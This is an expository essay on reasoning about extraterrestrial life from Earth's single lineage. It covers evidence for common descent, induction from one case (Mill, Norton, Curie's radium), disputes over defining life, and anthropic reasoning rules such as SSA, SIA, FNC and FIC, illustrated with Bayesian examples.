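# Reasoning about extraterrestrial life from a single known example

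## All known life as a single example

Every organism that biologists have examined descends from the same ancestral form of life. Earth's millions of species inherited much of what they have in common, so together they provide only one independent example from which to draw conclusions about life in general, including life on other planets. Philosophers and astrobiologists call this the N = 1 problem, after the statistical symbol for sample size. In *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*, the philosopher Cleland (2019) ranks it as the most significant challenge facing a universal theory of life, because one case is an unsafe basis for a generalization and because biochemists have established that life could differ from the familiar kind in significant ways at the molecular level.

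The French, Spanish and Italian words for night, *nuit*, *noche* and *notte*, all come from one Latin word, so they count as a single example of how humans name things. A person who knew only those three languages might wrongly suppose that people everywhere name the night with a word starting in n. Japanese, with *yoru*, would be a second, independent example. Biology has no second example of this kind, because all known life shares a common origin.

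### How the sample shrank to one

For nearly two thousand years, natural philosophers accepted spontaneous generation, the doctrine that living things regularly arise from non-living matter. The philosopher Carlos Mariscal, in his chapter of Dick (2015), *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth*, points out that this doctrine gave biology a sample size larger than one. If eels form from mud and maggots from meat, each kind of creature is a separate trial, and a pattern that holds across all of them has been tested many times. Mariscal argues that before Darwin, people could reasonably consider biology a universal science, like physics and chemistry, even without evidence of life elsewhere.

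Two nineteenth-century developments undermined that view. Louis Pasteur's experiments showed that life does not typically come from non-life, which marginalized the idea of spontaneous generation. Charles Darwin explained that new species descend, with modifications, from earlier species rather than arising separately. Together, these ideas imply that life descends from very few beginnings, perhaps one.

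In the *Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin wrote that animals descend from at most four or five progenitors and plants from an equal or lesser number. He inferred a single primordial form only by "analogy", which he warned may be a deceitful guide. If the several progenitors had arisen separately, biology would have had as many as ten examples of life. Koonin and Wolf (2010), in *The common ancestry of life*, write that the single-ancestor hypothesis remained an untested and hardly testable speculation for a century. Strong evidence came only with molecular biology, which is presumably why Cleland dates the discovery to the late twentieth century, while Mariscal starts the story with Darwin.

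### Weighing the evidence for common descent

Bayesian reasoning, a method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, is the easiest way to explain how strong that evidence is and why evidence on other questions about life is so much weaker.

Suppose someone in a windowless office wonders whether it is raining. The morning forecast gave a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. This is the prior, the probability before the new evidence. Then a colleague walks in with wet shoes. The chance of wet shoes is, say, 90% on a rainy day and 10% on a dry day, because of puddles. These figures are likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. They are easy to confuse with the probability of the hypothesis itself. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives the Bayes factor, here 9, which measures how strongly the evidence favours rain over no rain. Multiplying the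 prior odds by the Bayes factor gives odds of 9 to 4, so the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account, is about 69%.

In a desert town, where the forecast gave odds of 1 to 99, the same wet shoes would raise them only to 9 to 99, or about 8%. The same Bayes factor leads to a different conclusion because the prior odds are lower. Doctors use this arithmetic to interpret medical tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* explains that the prevalence of the disease is the prior and the accuracy of the test supplies the likelihoods.

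Suppose two organisms have the same trait, and the competing hypotheses are that they share an ancestor and that they do not. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, work out when the shared trait is strong evidence of a shared ancestor. Let p be the probability that a lineage has the trait. Two unrelated lineages must each acquire it separately, which has probability p × p. If the lineages share a recent ancestor, the trait needs to arise only once, with a probability of roughly p. The ratio of the second probability to the first is about 1/p, so an improbable trait is much better evidence than a probable one. Sharks and dolphins both have torpedo-shaped bodies, but natural selection would tend to produce that shape in large aquatic predators whether or not they were related, as the National Humanities Center's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in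 Darwin's Origin* (2010) explains. The tailbone that humans share with monkeys is better evidence because humans have no use for it.

The genetic code, the table by which cells translate genes into proteins, is the best-known trait of the improbable kind. Cells read a gene three chemical letters at a time, and each of the 64 possible triplets, or codons, stands for one of 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) or for "stop". Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, put the number of possible tables at about 10^84, but nearly all life uses the same one.

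In 1968, Francis Crick proposed that the genetic code is a "frozen accident". Sober and Steel (2002), in *Testing the Hypothesis of Common Ancestry*, give the example of the triplet UUU, which stands for the amino acid phenylalanine although there is no adaptive reason it should not stand for isoleucine. But once an organism depends on thousands of proteins, changing the meaning of a triplet alters many of them at once, often fatally. Mariscal compares this to swapping two letters on a keyboard, which garbles every text typed afterwards.

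Selection might drive unrelated lineages to the same genetic code, which raises p, but probably not by enough to matter. The code's layout is far from random. Codons that differ by one letter tend to stand for chemically similar amino acids, which reduces the effect of errors, and in earlier simulations that Seo and colleagues cite, only about one random code in a million did better. But Mariscal notes that thousands of possible codes would be equally good, so two separate origins would still have less than one chance in a thousand of settling on the same one, if nothing else favoured it.

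Time could also weaken the evidence, since descendants lose traits and unrelated lineages gain them. In the simplest model that Sober and Steel use, the Bayes factor for common ancestry is

1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−2rt),

where t is the time back to the shared ancestor and r is the rate at which lineages change the trait. Take p as 1 in 1,000. If the trait never changes, the Bayes factor is 1,000. If r × t is 1, it falls to about 136, and if r × t is 5, to 1.05, which is hardly evidence at all. A frozen trait is therefore valuable even when it is useful to its owners, because r stays close to zero across billions of years.

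The known exceptions to the standard genetic code look like small edits to one inherited table. *gTranslate*, a 2026 paper on software for detecting variant codes, reports that more than 99% of known species of bacteria and archaea (the two great groups of simple single-celled life) use the standard code. Most of the variants only give a "stop" triplet a new meaning, and none is a wholly different code of the sort that a separate origin might have produced.

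Other shared features also suggest a common ancestor. Organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, though the mirror-image forms would evidently work as well, and they use the same molecule, ATP, to transfer energy. Around 100 genes are nearly universal. Attempts to prove common ancestry statistically have been less successful. In 2010 the biochemist Douglas Theobald published a test that overwhelmingly favoured a single ancestor. Koonin and Wolf then ran the same kind of comparison on artificial protein sequences that resembled one another but had no history of descent, and it favoured common ancestry in all 100 trials. De Oliveira Martins and Posada (2014), in *Testing for Universal Common Ancestry*, found a similar bias when they simulated separate origins. Neither pair doubts that the sequences Theobald tested share an ancestor. Koonin and Wolf call the evidence from comparing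 genomes overwhelming, and they give a good reason. For about 10% of known enzyme functions, organisms have unrelated proteins that do the same job. Evolution evidently has several solutions available, so it is hard to believe that separate lineages arrived at nearly the same sequences in more than 100 proteins.

### The last universal common ancestor

Biologists call the organism at the base of this family tree LUCA, the last universal common ancestor. Its descendants split into the lines that led to bacteria and archaea. Despite its name, LUCA was neither the first living thing nor the only one alive at the time. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact*, reconstruct an organism that lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with some 2,600 proteins, comparable to a modern bacterium, and an early immune system against viruses.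 It lived in an established ecosystem, among other lineages that have left no known descendants.

Common descent therefore does not show that life on Earth began only once. Life may have started several times, with every line but one dying out, and Mariscal concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Life* that the evidence cannot distinguish that history from a single origin. Darwin suggested why later starts might leave no trace. In a letter imagining life beginning in a "warm little pond", he remarked that existing creatures would now instantly devour or absorb any matter that might develop into life. Chance would further reduce the number of surviving lines, much as surnames vanish from a village over the generations. Sober and Steel point out that nobody has quantified this argument, since both the expected number of starts and the time the other lines would need to die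 out are unknown. Still, the argument makes the lack of a second surviving family tree poor evidence that life rarely begins. N = 1 refers to the examples available for study, and the number of times life has actually begun could be much larger.

### Three questions about life elsewhere

Discussions of "alien life" tend to conflate the questions of how often life arises, what it is like, and whether any of it thinks or feels. The single known example is relevant to each question in a different way.

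Earth provides only one example of life arising, with a rough date, as evidence of how often it happens. The origin of life from non-living matter is called abiogenesis, and the quantity of interest is usually the abiogenesis rate, written λ, which is the probability per unit time that life starts on a suitable planet. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf, in Scientific American's *Life's Probability Problem*, separates the chance that a whole planet produces life from the chance that any one pond or hydrothermal pore does. A planet may simply have enough of these small sites for life to start in one of them, or the process may need cycles and feedbacks on a planetary scale.

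Earth provides an enormous amount of detail about life, but all of it comes from organisms that are related to one another. The evidence about minds comes from humans and some other animals, which occupy a few late branches of the same evolutionary tree.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), David Kipping favours a fast start to life over a slow one by a factor of at least 3, given conditions like the early Earth's, but also gives odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely emerges. Both results would fit a galaxy where microbes are common and intelligent life is rare.

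We could know what life must be like without knowing how common it is. Mariscal discusses an argument that heredity everywhere must be digital, written in discrete symbols like the letters of a gene, because repeated analog copying adds noise until the message is unreadable, as with photocopies of photocopies. If the argument is right, it applies whether life exists on one planet or a billion.

A radio message from another star could show that something there reasons, but it would not reveal the chemistry of the senders' bodies or how many planets have only microbes. It also might not show that the senders feel anything.

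### Ordinary risk and radical uncertainty

The Bayes factor for common descent is so large that almost any reasonable prior leads to the same conclusion. The prior matters much more when estimating how often life arises, because the Bayes factor there is small. With Kipping's minimum factor of 3, a person who began with even odds between fast and slow abiogenesis ends at 3 to 1, but a person who began at 1 to 1,000 ends at 3 to 1,000, still nearly certain that it is slow. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that the posterior depends mainly on the choice of prior, and that the evidence is consistent with an arbitrarily low probability of abiogenesis.

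A weather forecaster can take a prior from decades of records, but nobody has records of whether life began on other planets. A century ago, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities of events are known or could be known, from uncertainty, where nobody can attach numerical probabilities to events. Milton Friedman rejected the distinction, as John Kay recounts in SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*. Friedman belonged to a school that derived the existence of personal probabilities from its account of rationality, and on that view a rational person always has a prior.

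In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay and King (2020) revive a version of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces ordinary risk, because the player can list the pockets, knows the chance of each, and can calculate the chance of even a long, improbable losing streak. Under radical uncertainty, people cannot list all the possibilities, or cannot give them well-founded probabilities. Kay and King use the example of Covid-19, where experts knew that pandemics were likely but did not know enough to put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019.

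The origin of life looks much more like the pandemic than the wheel. Chemists have proposed many partial routes from non-living matter to a cell, but they have no complete list of possible routes and no empirical estimate of how often any succeeds.

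## When one example supports a general claim

A single observation is sometimes enough to establish a general truth. In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), John Stuart Mill gives the example of a chemist who announces a new substance and describes its properties. Other chemists who trust the work assume that every sample will behave the same way, and would wait for someone to repeat the experiment only if they suspected a mistake in it. By contrast, Mill thought that all the sightings of black crows in recorded history could not outweigh one reliable witness who had caught a grey crow in some unexplored region. He asked why a single instance is sometimes enough when "myriads of concurring instances" are sometimes not. Anyone who could answer, he wrote, had solved the problem of induction, which is the problem of what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved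 ones.

The N = 1 problem about life is a version of Mill's puzzle about why one example sometimes supports a general claim while many examples sometimes don't. Chemists generalize about a new substance from one sample, but seeing many black crows doesn't establish that all crows are black. If only the number of examples mattered, a chemist with one sample would be no better able to generalize than a biologist with one kind of life. Whether we can generalize from life on Earth therefore depends on whether life is more like the new substance or the crows.

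### Melting points and feathers

A chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of gallium, about 30 °C, can expect any other pure sample, on any planet, to melt at the same temperature under the same pressure. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans cannot be nearly as confident that the next one will be white. Europeans believed for many centuries that all swans were white, until they came across black ones.

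The chemist has background knowledge that the bird-watcher lacks. Pure samples of an element consist of the same sort of atom, and the melting point depends on how strongly those atoms hold together, so the samples should all melt at the same temperature. The chemist already accepts the rule that each pure element has its own melting point, and the measurement supplies the value. Feather colour depends on pigments that vary between closely related species and sometimes between a parent and its chick, so no similar rule lets the bird-watcher infer the colour of all swans from one.

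A kind of creature can be uniform in one respect and variable in another. Mill mentions the old tale, repeated by the Roman naturalist Pliny, of men whose heads grow beneath their shoulders. He thought people were right to keep rejecting it even after they had been wrong that all swans were white, because it is much easier to believe that a bird's colour varies than that the position of a man's head does. So we have to ask separately whether life is uniform in its proteins, its genes, its cells, and so on.

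Mill also said that an absence of known exceptions supports a general claim only if we have reason to believe we would have known of any exceptions. Biologists cannot meet that condition for life on other planets, because nobody has been able to examine any. Our failure to find an organism without proteins is therefore very weak evidence that all organisms everywhere have them.

### Norton's material theory of induction

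In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton develops the appeal to background knowledge into a general account. Logicians have long looked for a rule of the form "some As are B, therefore all As are B" that would work whatever A and B stood for. Norton argues that there is no such rule. He writes that "all induction is local", meaning that facts about a subject make an induction good or bad, and only within that subject.

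His main example is Marie Curie's work on radium. Curie had to process tons of uranium ore residue and carry out several thousand crystallizations to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium. In her 1903 thesis, she remarked in passing that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like those of barium chloride. Hardly anyone had seen a radium chloride crystal, but Ernest Rutherford repeated the statement in 1913 as a fact about radium salts in general, and neither of them seems to have thought it needed defending.

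A rule that infers "all A are B" from "some A are B" cannot account for their confidence, because most choices of A and B produce bad inferences. Curie's samples were all in Paris, but nobody would conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris. Even sensible descriptions of a crystal often fail to generalize. A grain of table salt may be a perfect cube, but salt can also grow as eight-sided crystals if urea is present. Membership of the cubic system does generalize, because it is a more abstract property that covers many shapes with three equal axes at right angles. Crystallographers took generations to find descriptions that generalize in this way.

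Curie's inference rests on an idea from René Just Haüy, who proposed around 1800 that each crystalline substance consists of tiny blocks of one characteristic shape. If that were strictly true, chemists could deduce the form of every sample of a substance from one good sample. But carbon forms both graphite and diamond, and by Curie's time textbooks routinely listed such cases, so chemists could rely only on the weaker principle that a substance *generally* has one form. An inference from one sample could therefore fail if the new salt was one of those with several forms, a risk that chemists can investigate. Curie reduced the risk of error by claiming only that radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride. Because the two metals behave so similarly, a second form in one chloride would probably turn up in the other too.

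Norton does not think it helps to say, as many philosophers would, that the inference works because radium chloride is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not people find it useful. Being a perfect cube is surely a natural property, but it doesn't generalize. Philosophers also often describe natural kinds as the categories that support induction, which makes the explanation circular.

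One worry about Norton's account is that the background facts need support too, and scientists can only have learned them by earlier inductions. This seems tolerable for crystals, because chemists had spent a century comparing different substances. Curie had only a few specimens of one salt, but she could draw on a large sample of other salts, which showed that specimens of the same salt tend to have the same crystal form. Biologists know of only one kind of life, so they cannot have learned by comparison whether living things with separate origins tend to have the same chemistry. Any grounds for expecting all life to share a feature have to come from elsewhere, such as physics or the theory of evolution, as in what Mariscal calls universal biology.

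### What a single draw is worth

One example provides some information even without such grounds. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show how much with the case of Alice. She was born in Wales, has lived her whole life in a jail cell, and has no idea how many people live in Wales or the United States. She treats herself as a random draw from the two populations combined. How should her birthplace affect her view of which population is larger?

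Let f be the Welsh share of the combined population. Alice starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of f between 0 and 1 as equally probable, so she gives Wales a 1/2 chance of being larger. If the share is f, the likelihood of drawing a Welsh person is simply f. Multiplying the flat prior by this likelihood gives a posterior that climbs in a straight line, with density 2f (the 2 makes the total probability equal to 1). The probability that Wales is larger is the area under that line between 1/2 and 1:

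∫ 2f df, from 1/2 to 1, = 1² − (1/2)² = 3/4.

One case has raised the probability from 1/2 to 3/4. Alice would be wrong, because the United States has about a hundred times as many people.

The same arithmetic applies to life. Suppose all living things build their proteins from either left-handed or right-handed amino acids, and Earth is a random draw from the planets that have life (a form of the mediocrity principle, which assumes that Earth is typical). With a uniform prior on the share of these planets that have left-handed life, Earth's left-handed life gives a probability of 3/4 that most of them have left-handed life.

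The draw leaves the share of left-handed life very uncertain, but it makes a small share unlikely. The chance that left-handed life makes up less than a tenth of the total falls from 10% to 1%, while the chance that it makes up more than nine tenths rises only from 10% to 19%. The expected share is two thirds, so a biologist should offer odds of just 2 to 1 that the next inhabited planet will match Earth.

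One example gives weaker support for a general claim when there are many possible types. Brewer and colleagues extend the calculation to several countries and find that Wales still has a 3/4 chance of being larger than the United States. But a type is much more likely to outnumber one particular rival than to be the majority. With ten possible chemistries and an equally flat prior, the one we observe would have an expected share of 2/11, about 18%, and only about a 1% chance of making up more than half.

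The likelihood also does not depend on the total population, so Alice's birthplace gives her no information about how many people there are unless her prior links the Welsh share to the total. Similarly, the handedness of life on Earth gives a biologist no information about how many planets have life.

Nor can the uniform prior ever lead to the sort of conclusion that chemists draw. It spreads the probability over infinitely many values of f, so the single value f = 1, where all life is left-handed, has a probability of zero and keeps it however many left-handed planets turn up. Anyone who wants to allow for a universal rule has to put it in by hand. Let u be the prior probability that all life has the same handedness, divided equally between all-left and all-right, and let the remaining 1 − u go to the flat prior. The probability of finding left-handed life on Earth is then u/2 + (1 − u)/2,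 which is 1/2, and

P(all life is left-handed, given that Earth's is) = (u/2) ÷ (1/2) = u.

After observing left-handed life on Earth, a biologist who was 99% sure that all life has the same handedness becomes 99% sure that all life is left-handed, while one who was 1% sure becomes 1% sure. The observation shows which handedness is universal, if one is, but doesn't change the probability that one is.

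This largely answers Mill. A chemist starts with u close to 1 for crystal form, while an ornithologist starts with a much lower value for plumage. Norton complains that the numbers that matter in Bayesian treatments of induction come from outside the calculation, and he is plainly right here. Still, the algebra shows where background knowledge has to enter. For most features of life, nobody has a well-founded value of u.

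### Whether life is a uniform kind

Stephen Jay Gould points out in an essay for Time that common descent would make life on Earth consistent whether LUCA's biochemistry was the only workable one or one among a million. That consistency therefore doesn't show that u is high.

Cleland also doubts whether the chemical elements of life on Earth are representative, because astrobiologists have explored how molecules based on elements other than carbon might carry out metabolism and genetic reproduction. Nobody has found or built such an organism, so these possibilities are better evidence that u should not be very close to 1 than that it is low.

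Cleland also argues more generally that one example cannot reveal which features of life are essential. Mariscal's chapter of Dick recounts her comparison with alchemy. Some alchemists classed several liquids together as waters, including *aqua fortis* ("strong water"), which is nitric acid, and *aqua regia* ("royal water"), a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acids. The grouping made some sense, since all of them are clear liquids that dissolve things. But an alchemist who had worked out what these liquids have in common would have been no closer to knowing what water is. As Cleland (2022) points out in *Why the term ‘life’ is important to research in astrobiology*, the alchemists thought water was an indivisible element, so they could not have listed its composition among its properties. Cleland suspects that replication, metabolism and Darwinian evolution, which biologists usually list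 as features of life, may be equally misleading.

The comparison with the alchemists is a good warning, but it does not quite fit the N = 1 problem. The alchemists had plenty of water and other liquids to compare it with, but they lacked a theory of matter. Once chemists had one, they did not need a second kind of water to discover that water is H2O.

Her other comparison, which fits better, is to a zoologist who has to say what all mammals have in common but has only ever seen zebras. The zoologist might choose stripes, hooves or walking on four legs, and disregard mammary glands because only the females have them. Mariscal replies that mammals are a bad test, because only a common origin unites them and there was never much reason to expect laws about them. The zoologist could still work out why a zebra's legs are all roughly the same length and what its eyes are for, and could reasonably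 expect similar adaptations in similar animals under similar pressures. He concludes that N = 1 is a reason to be cautious about each generalization, not to give up on all of them.

Mariscal's reply works for features whose causes we understand. The zoologist cannot use it to learn what makes something a mammal, and Mariscal does not claim otherwise. He is asking what we can expect to find wherever things evolve, and a biologist could make good progress on that without being able to answer Cleland's question of what makes something alive.

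### The dispute over defining life

Cleland advises against trying to define life. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining ‘Life’*, argue that a definition only analyses a concept that people already have. This works well enough for "bachelor", which just means an unmarried man, but not for natural kinds such as water. Before molecular theory, people could only list properties of water, like being wet, tasteless and odourless, and they could have argued forever about which of them mattered. "Water is H2O" was a discovery, and it covers ice and steam as well as the liquid. Cleland and Chyba think that disputes over the definition of life will be just as endless until biologists have a comparable theory of living systems.

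The astrobiologist Jan Spacek has argued that researchers should drop the word "life" if they cannot define it. Cleland (2022) disagrees in *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term ‘life’*, and argues that the names of natural kinds are useful in science even though nobody can define them.

Alvarado observes in *¿Es la vida una clase natural?* (2023) that all this depends on life being a natural kind. Cleland and Chyba admit that it may not be one, in which case its definition is a matter of linguistic choice. Some philosophers have already concluded that it isn't one, because the search for unifying principles has been disappointing. Cleland calls this conclusion premature in *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?* (2013), because the search has had only one example to work with, and that example may be unrepresentative. That seems right, but by the same reasoning one example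 is also too little to show that life is a natural kind.

Most people who defend operational definitions of life do not claim to have found its essence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on life distinguishes these definitions, which only have to narrow down what researchers study, from theoretical ones, which a single counterexample can refute. NASA's operational definition is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Critics object that a mule is sterile and so cannot take part in evolution. This is a fair objection to a theory of life, but a definition that excludes mules would not cause a space mission to miss life on Mars.

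Defenders of definitions can also point out that a search for life has to assume something about what it is looking for. Cleland and Chyba accept this, and give the example of NASA's Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976. The landers carried an instrument for detecting organic molecules, which nobody had intended as a test for life. When it found none, many scientists took this as a strong reason to reject an apparently positive result from one of the biology experiments on board. Later work suggested that the instrument would have missed as many as a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. The scientists had in effect used a biochemical definition of life without stating it. The example supports writing the definition down, where other people can challenge it, at least as well as it supports the critics' case against definitions.

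Cleland prefers tentative criteria, which identify things worth investigating without settling whether they are alive. A sensible researcher would use a working definition in much the same way, so the practical difference is in how researchers treat something strange that fails the test. The chemist Steven Benner has tried to find a middle way with his "definition-theory", a definition that belongs to a broader theory with consequences beyond life itself. Primordial Scoop's *Universal Theory of Life, a debate* (2021) presents this idea. A reply on Primordial Scoop objects that his version is too vague to explain how living things sustain themselves, and that researchers with only one example of life do not yet have the general theory it would need.

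### A virus and a self-copying molecule

A virus is a piece of genetic material in a protein coat, and it can reproduce only by using the machinery of a cell. Viruses evolve, so they satisfy half of NASA's definition. The other half requires them to be self-sustaining, and whether they are depends on how strictly one reads the term, since tapeworms cannot live without a host either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also includes a definition that Schulze-Makuch and colleagues proposed in 2002. It requires living things to transform energy to maintain themselves, and a virus outside a cell does not. Some biologists call viruses alive, some do not, and others count them as alive only inside an infected cell.

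Cleland would leave open whether viruses are alive, and doing so does little harm. Virologists know how viruses reproduce, and neither answer would change what they expect to happen in an infected cell. Whether we called a virus alive would hardly matter on Mars either, because finding one there would imply that there were, or had been, cells for it to infect.

Self-copying molecules are harder to classify. In 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce reported RNA molecules that assemble copies of one another from smaller pieces. Alexander Oparin's 1961 definition counts any system capable of replication and mutation as alive, so molecules like these would qualify once they could pass on their copying errors. It is less clear whether they would qualify under NASA's definition, which Joyce had formulated, because chemists have to keep supplying the pieces.

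Anyone who adopts a Darwinian definition must say that life began when Darwinian evolution began. Cleland and Chyba mention a less popular hypothesis, due to Freeman Dyson, in which protein-based cells metabolized and reproduced before any exact copying of genes. Those cells would not count as alive under the definition, so a chemist who relied on it might make something like them in the laboratory and think the experiment had failed. Cleland's worry that definitions can blind researchers is realistic here.

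An estimate of how often life begins depends on what counts as life. If a self-copying molecule is enough, the abiogenesis rate λ could be high even if hardly any of these molecules ever lead to a cell. The rate for cells could be far lower, by an unknown factor. The oldest reliable traces of life on Earth, from about 3.5 billion years ago, are shapes and carbon ratios left by microbes, so they date cells rather than whatever came before them.

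## What follows from the fact that we exist

We can't infer that most habitable planets have life just because Earth does, even though Earth is the only obviously habitable planet anyone has been able to study closely. Francis Crick called this inference false in 1981 and suggested calling it the "statistical fallacy". The astrophysicist Brandon Carter explained the error in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983).

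### Carter's argument

Carter gives the example of a barn that is losing wheat. The farmer thinks that mice and rats are equally likely to be responsible, has only a mousetrap, and catches a mouse with it. The catch leaves the odds at 1 to 1, because the trap is too small to hold a rat and, unless mice were very rare, would have caught a mouse under either theory.

His argument about life has the same form. Suppose that life is either common on habitable planets or very rare even on the best of them. Observers can exist only where life has arisen, and the first planet they examine is their own, so they will find life on it whether life is common or rare. The likelihood of the observation is therefore 1 under both hypotheses, the Bayes factor is 1, and the posterior equals the prior.

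A second inhabited planet would be much more informative, as long as astronomers had picked it at random from the habitable ones. The chance of finding life on a randomly chosen planet is 1 in 2 if life arises on half of habitable planets, and one in a million if it arises on one in a million. Finding life there would therefore favour the first hypothesis by a factor of 500,000.

The argument also applies to later stages of evolution. Even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence, every civilization will find that its own planet did, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out. Carter called the general idea the anthropic principle and came to regret the name, because it suggests that the principle is only about humans. Any extraterrestrial civilization would have to allow for the same bias. (His argument about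 hard steps is a separate one, which also uses the date at which humans evolved.)

### A lottery winner on television

Suppose a television programme interviews one person about a lottery and invites only winners. The viewers don't know whether one ticket in ten wins or one in ten million. They learn nothing about the odds from hearing that the guest won, because any guest would have won. So far, the analogy supports Carter's argument.

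But there has to be a winner to invite. If the organizers sold only 100 tickets and one in ten million wins, the chance of any winner is about 1 in 100,000, so the guest's appearance would be strong evidence for the better odds. If they sold a billion tickets, there would be about 100 winners even at the worse odds, and viewers would learn nothing about the odds from her appearance. Similarly, Carter's argument works only if the universe has enough habitable planets for life to appear somewhere even if it is rare.

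The winner ends up agreeing with the viewers, even though she held a ticket before the draw and would have been around to see it lose. Her ticket was a million times more likely to win at the better odds, so winning gives her a Bayes factor of a million in favour of those odds. Then the programme picks her as its guest. With a billion tickets sold, she would be competing with about 100 million other winners at the better odds and only about 100 at the worse odds, so the invitation gives her a factor of a million in favour of the worse odds, and the two factors cancel. If the programme had interviewed every winner, she would still have a factor of a million in favour of the better odds.

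Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether our existence is like winning the lottery, like being the guest, or like both together.

### Four rules for reasoning from existence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the principle that people should reason as if they were random samples from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings.

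Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), people should treat their own existence as evidence that there are many observers. In the usual version, they multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies. Some astrobiologists use this rule. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), for example, uses it to make predictions about civilizations in other galaxies.

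The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers both assumptions ad hoc. He proposes full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), in which people take into account everything they remember, even the name of their kindergarten teacher. But they use only the fact that *somebody* with those memories exists, and ignore the "indexical" fact that they are that person. A larger population is more likely to include someone with exactly these memories, so FNC usually favours large populations, as SIA does.

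Brewer and colleagues propose a rule that restores the indexical fact, which they call full indexical conditioning (FIC). Alice, the prisoner from Wales, now has two pieces of data: someone with her memories exists, and she, out of all the observers in the universe, is the one doing the reasoning. Neal had considered and rejected this rule because it seemed to give each person a mystical "essence" in addition to their memories. Brewer and colleagues reply with the example of a professor who writes a computer program to analyse its user's memories. If the universe has a thousand observers, the professor cannot predict which of them will use the program and so should give each a chance of 1 in 1,000, which doesn't require assuming that observers have essences.

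In terms of the lottery, FNC counts only the win, while FIC counts the invitation too.

Brewer and colleagues compare FNC and FIC in a universe with N sites where life could arise. Each site has a probability θ of producing life, and a site with life has a probability φ of producing observers. For simplicity, each site with observers has exactly one observer, though allowing more gives the same result. Any given observer has a tiny probability ε of having all of Alice's memories.

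Under SSA, Alice is a random observer, so she is certain to find that she is an observer. As Carter concluded, the likelihood is 1 whatever θ and φ are, provided there are any observers.

Under SIA, each hypothesis gains in proportion to the expected number of observers, Nθφ. Under FNC, the likelihood is the probability that at least one site produces Alice:

1 − (1 − θφε)^N ≈ Nθφε.

FIC adds her selection. If there are M observers, the probability that one of them is Alice is about εM, and the probability that she is then the one selected is 1/M. The product is ε however large M is, unless M is zero. All that matters is whether there are any observers at all, so the likelihood is

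ε × (1 − (1 − θφ)^N).

The factor ε is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels. The table compares a universe where one site in a thousand produces observers (θφ = 10^−3) with one where one in a billion does (θφ = 10^−9).

| Rule | Likelihood, ignoring constants | Bayes factor for common observers, N = 10^12 | Bayes factor for common observers, N = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
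| SIA | Nθφ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| FNC | Nθφ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| FIC | 1 − (1 − θφ)^N | 1 | about 1,000 |

With only a million sites, the pessimistic hypothesis gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone exists anywhere. Under FIC, this low chance counts against the hypothesis, as it would for the viewers if they knew that the lottery had sold very few tickets.

### The presumptuous philosopher

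The rules differ most for someone who starts out very unsure how common life is. Suppose Alice gives θ a log-uniform prior from 10^−30 to 1, so that every power of ten is equally probable. She then gives θ a 10% chance of being above 0.001, since that range covers three of the thirty powers of ten. She gives φ a similar prior.

The density of a log-uniform prior is proportional to 1/θ and the FNC likelihood is proportional to θ, so the posterior is flat between roughly 0 and 1. Alice would therefore be 99.9% sure that θ is above 0.001, meaning that more than one suitable site in a thousand has life. Without leaving her cell or knowing any astronomy, she would conclude that the Milky Way almost certainly has a great many inhabited planets.

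FIC gives her much less confidence than this. With a million sites, the factor 1 − (1 − θφ)^N is almost exactly 1 when θφ is 10^−3, about 0.63 when it is 10^−6, and about 0.001 when it is 10^−9. Alice learns little more than that θφ is probably not far below 1/N, which is also a lower limit on the corresponding fractions in the Drake equation. Neal puts the number of stars in the observable universe at roughly 10^22. If each had one suitable site, θφ could be as low as 10^−22, with perhaps one inhabited site in the observable universe, and Alice's existence would be only weak evidence against it.

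Critics call conclusions like the 99.9% figure presumptuous, after a story in Bostrom and Ćirković's *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. In 2100, physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

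Ken Olum, who defends SIA, accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally plausible beforehand. But he suggests that people may have reason to find a theory less plausible the larger the universe it proposes. If a stranger offers to turn one dollar into ten by tomorrow, you will probably refuse. You will also refuse if the offer is ten million, so your trust must fall at least as fast as the promised payment rises.

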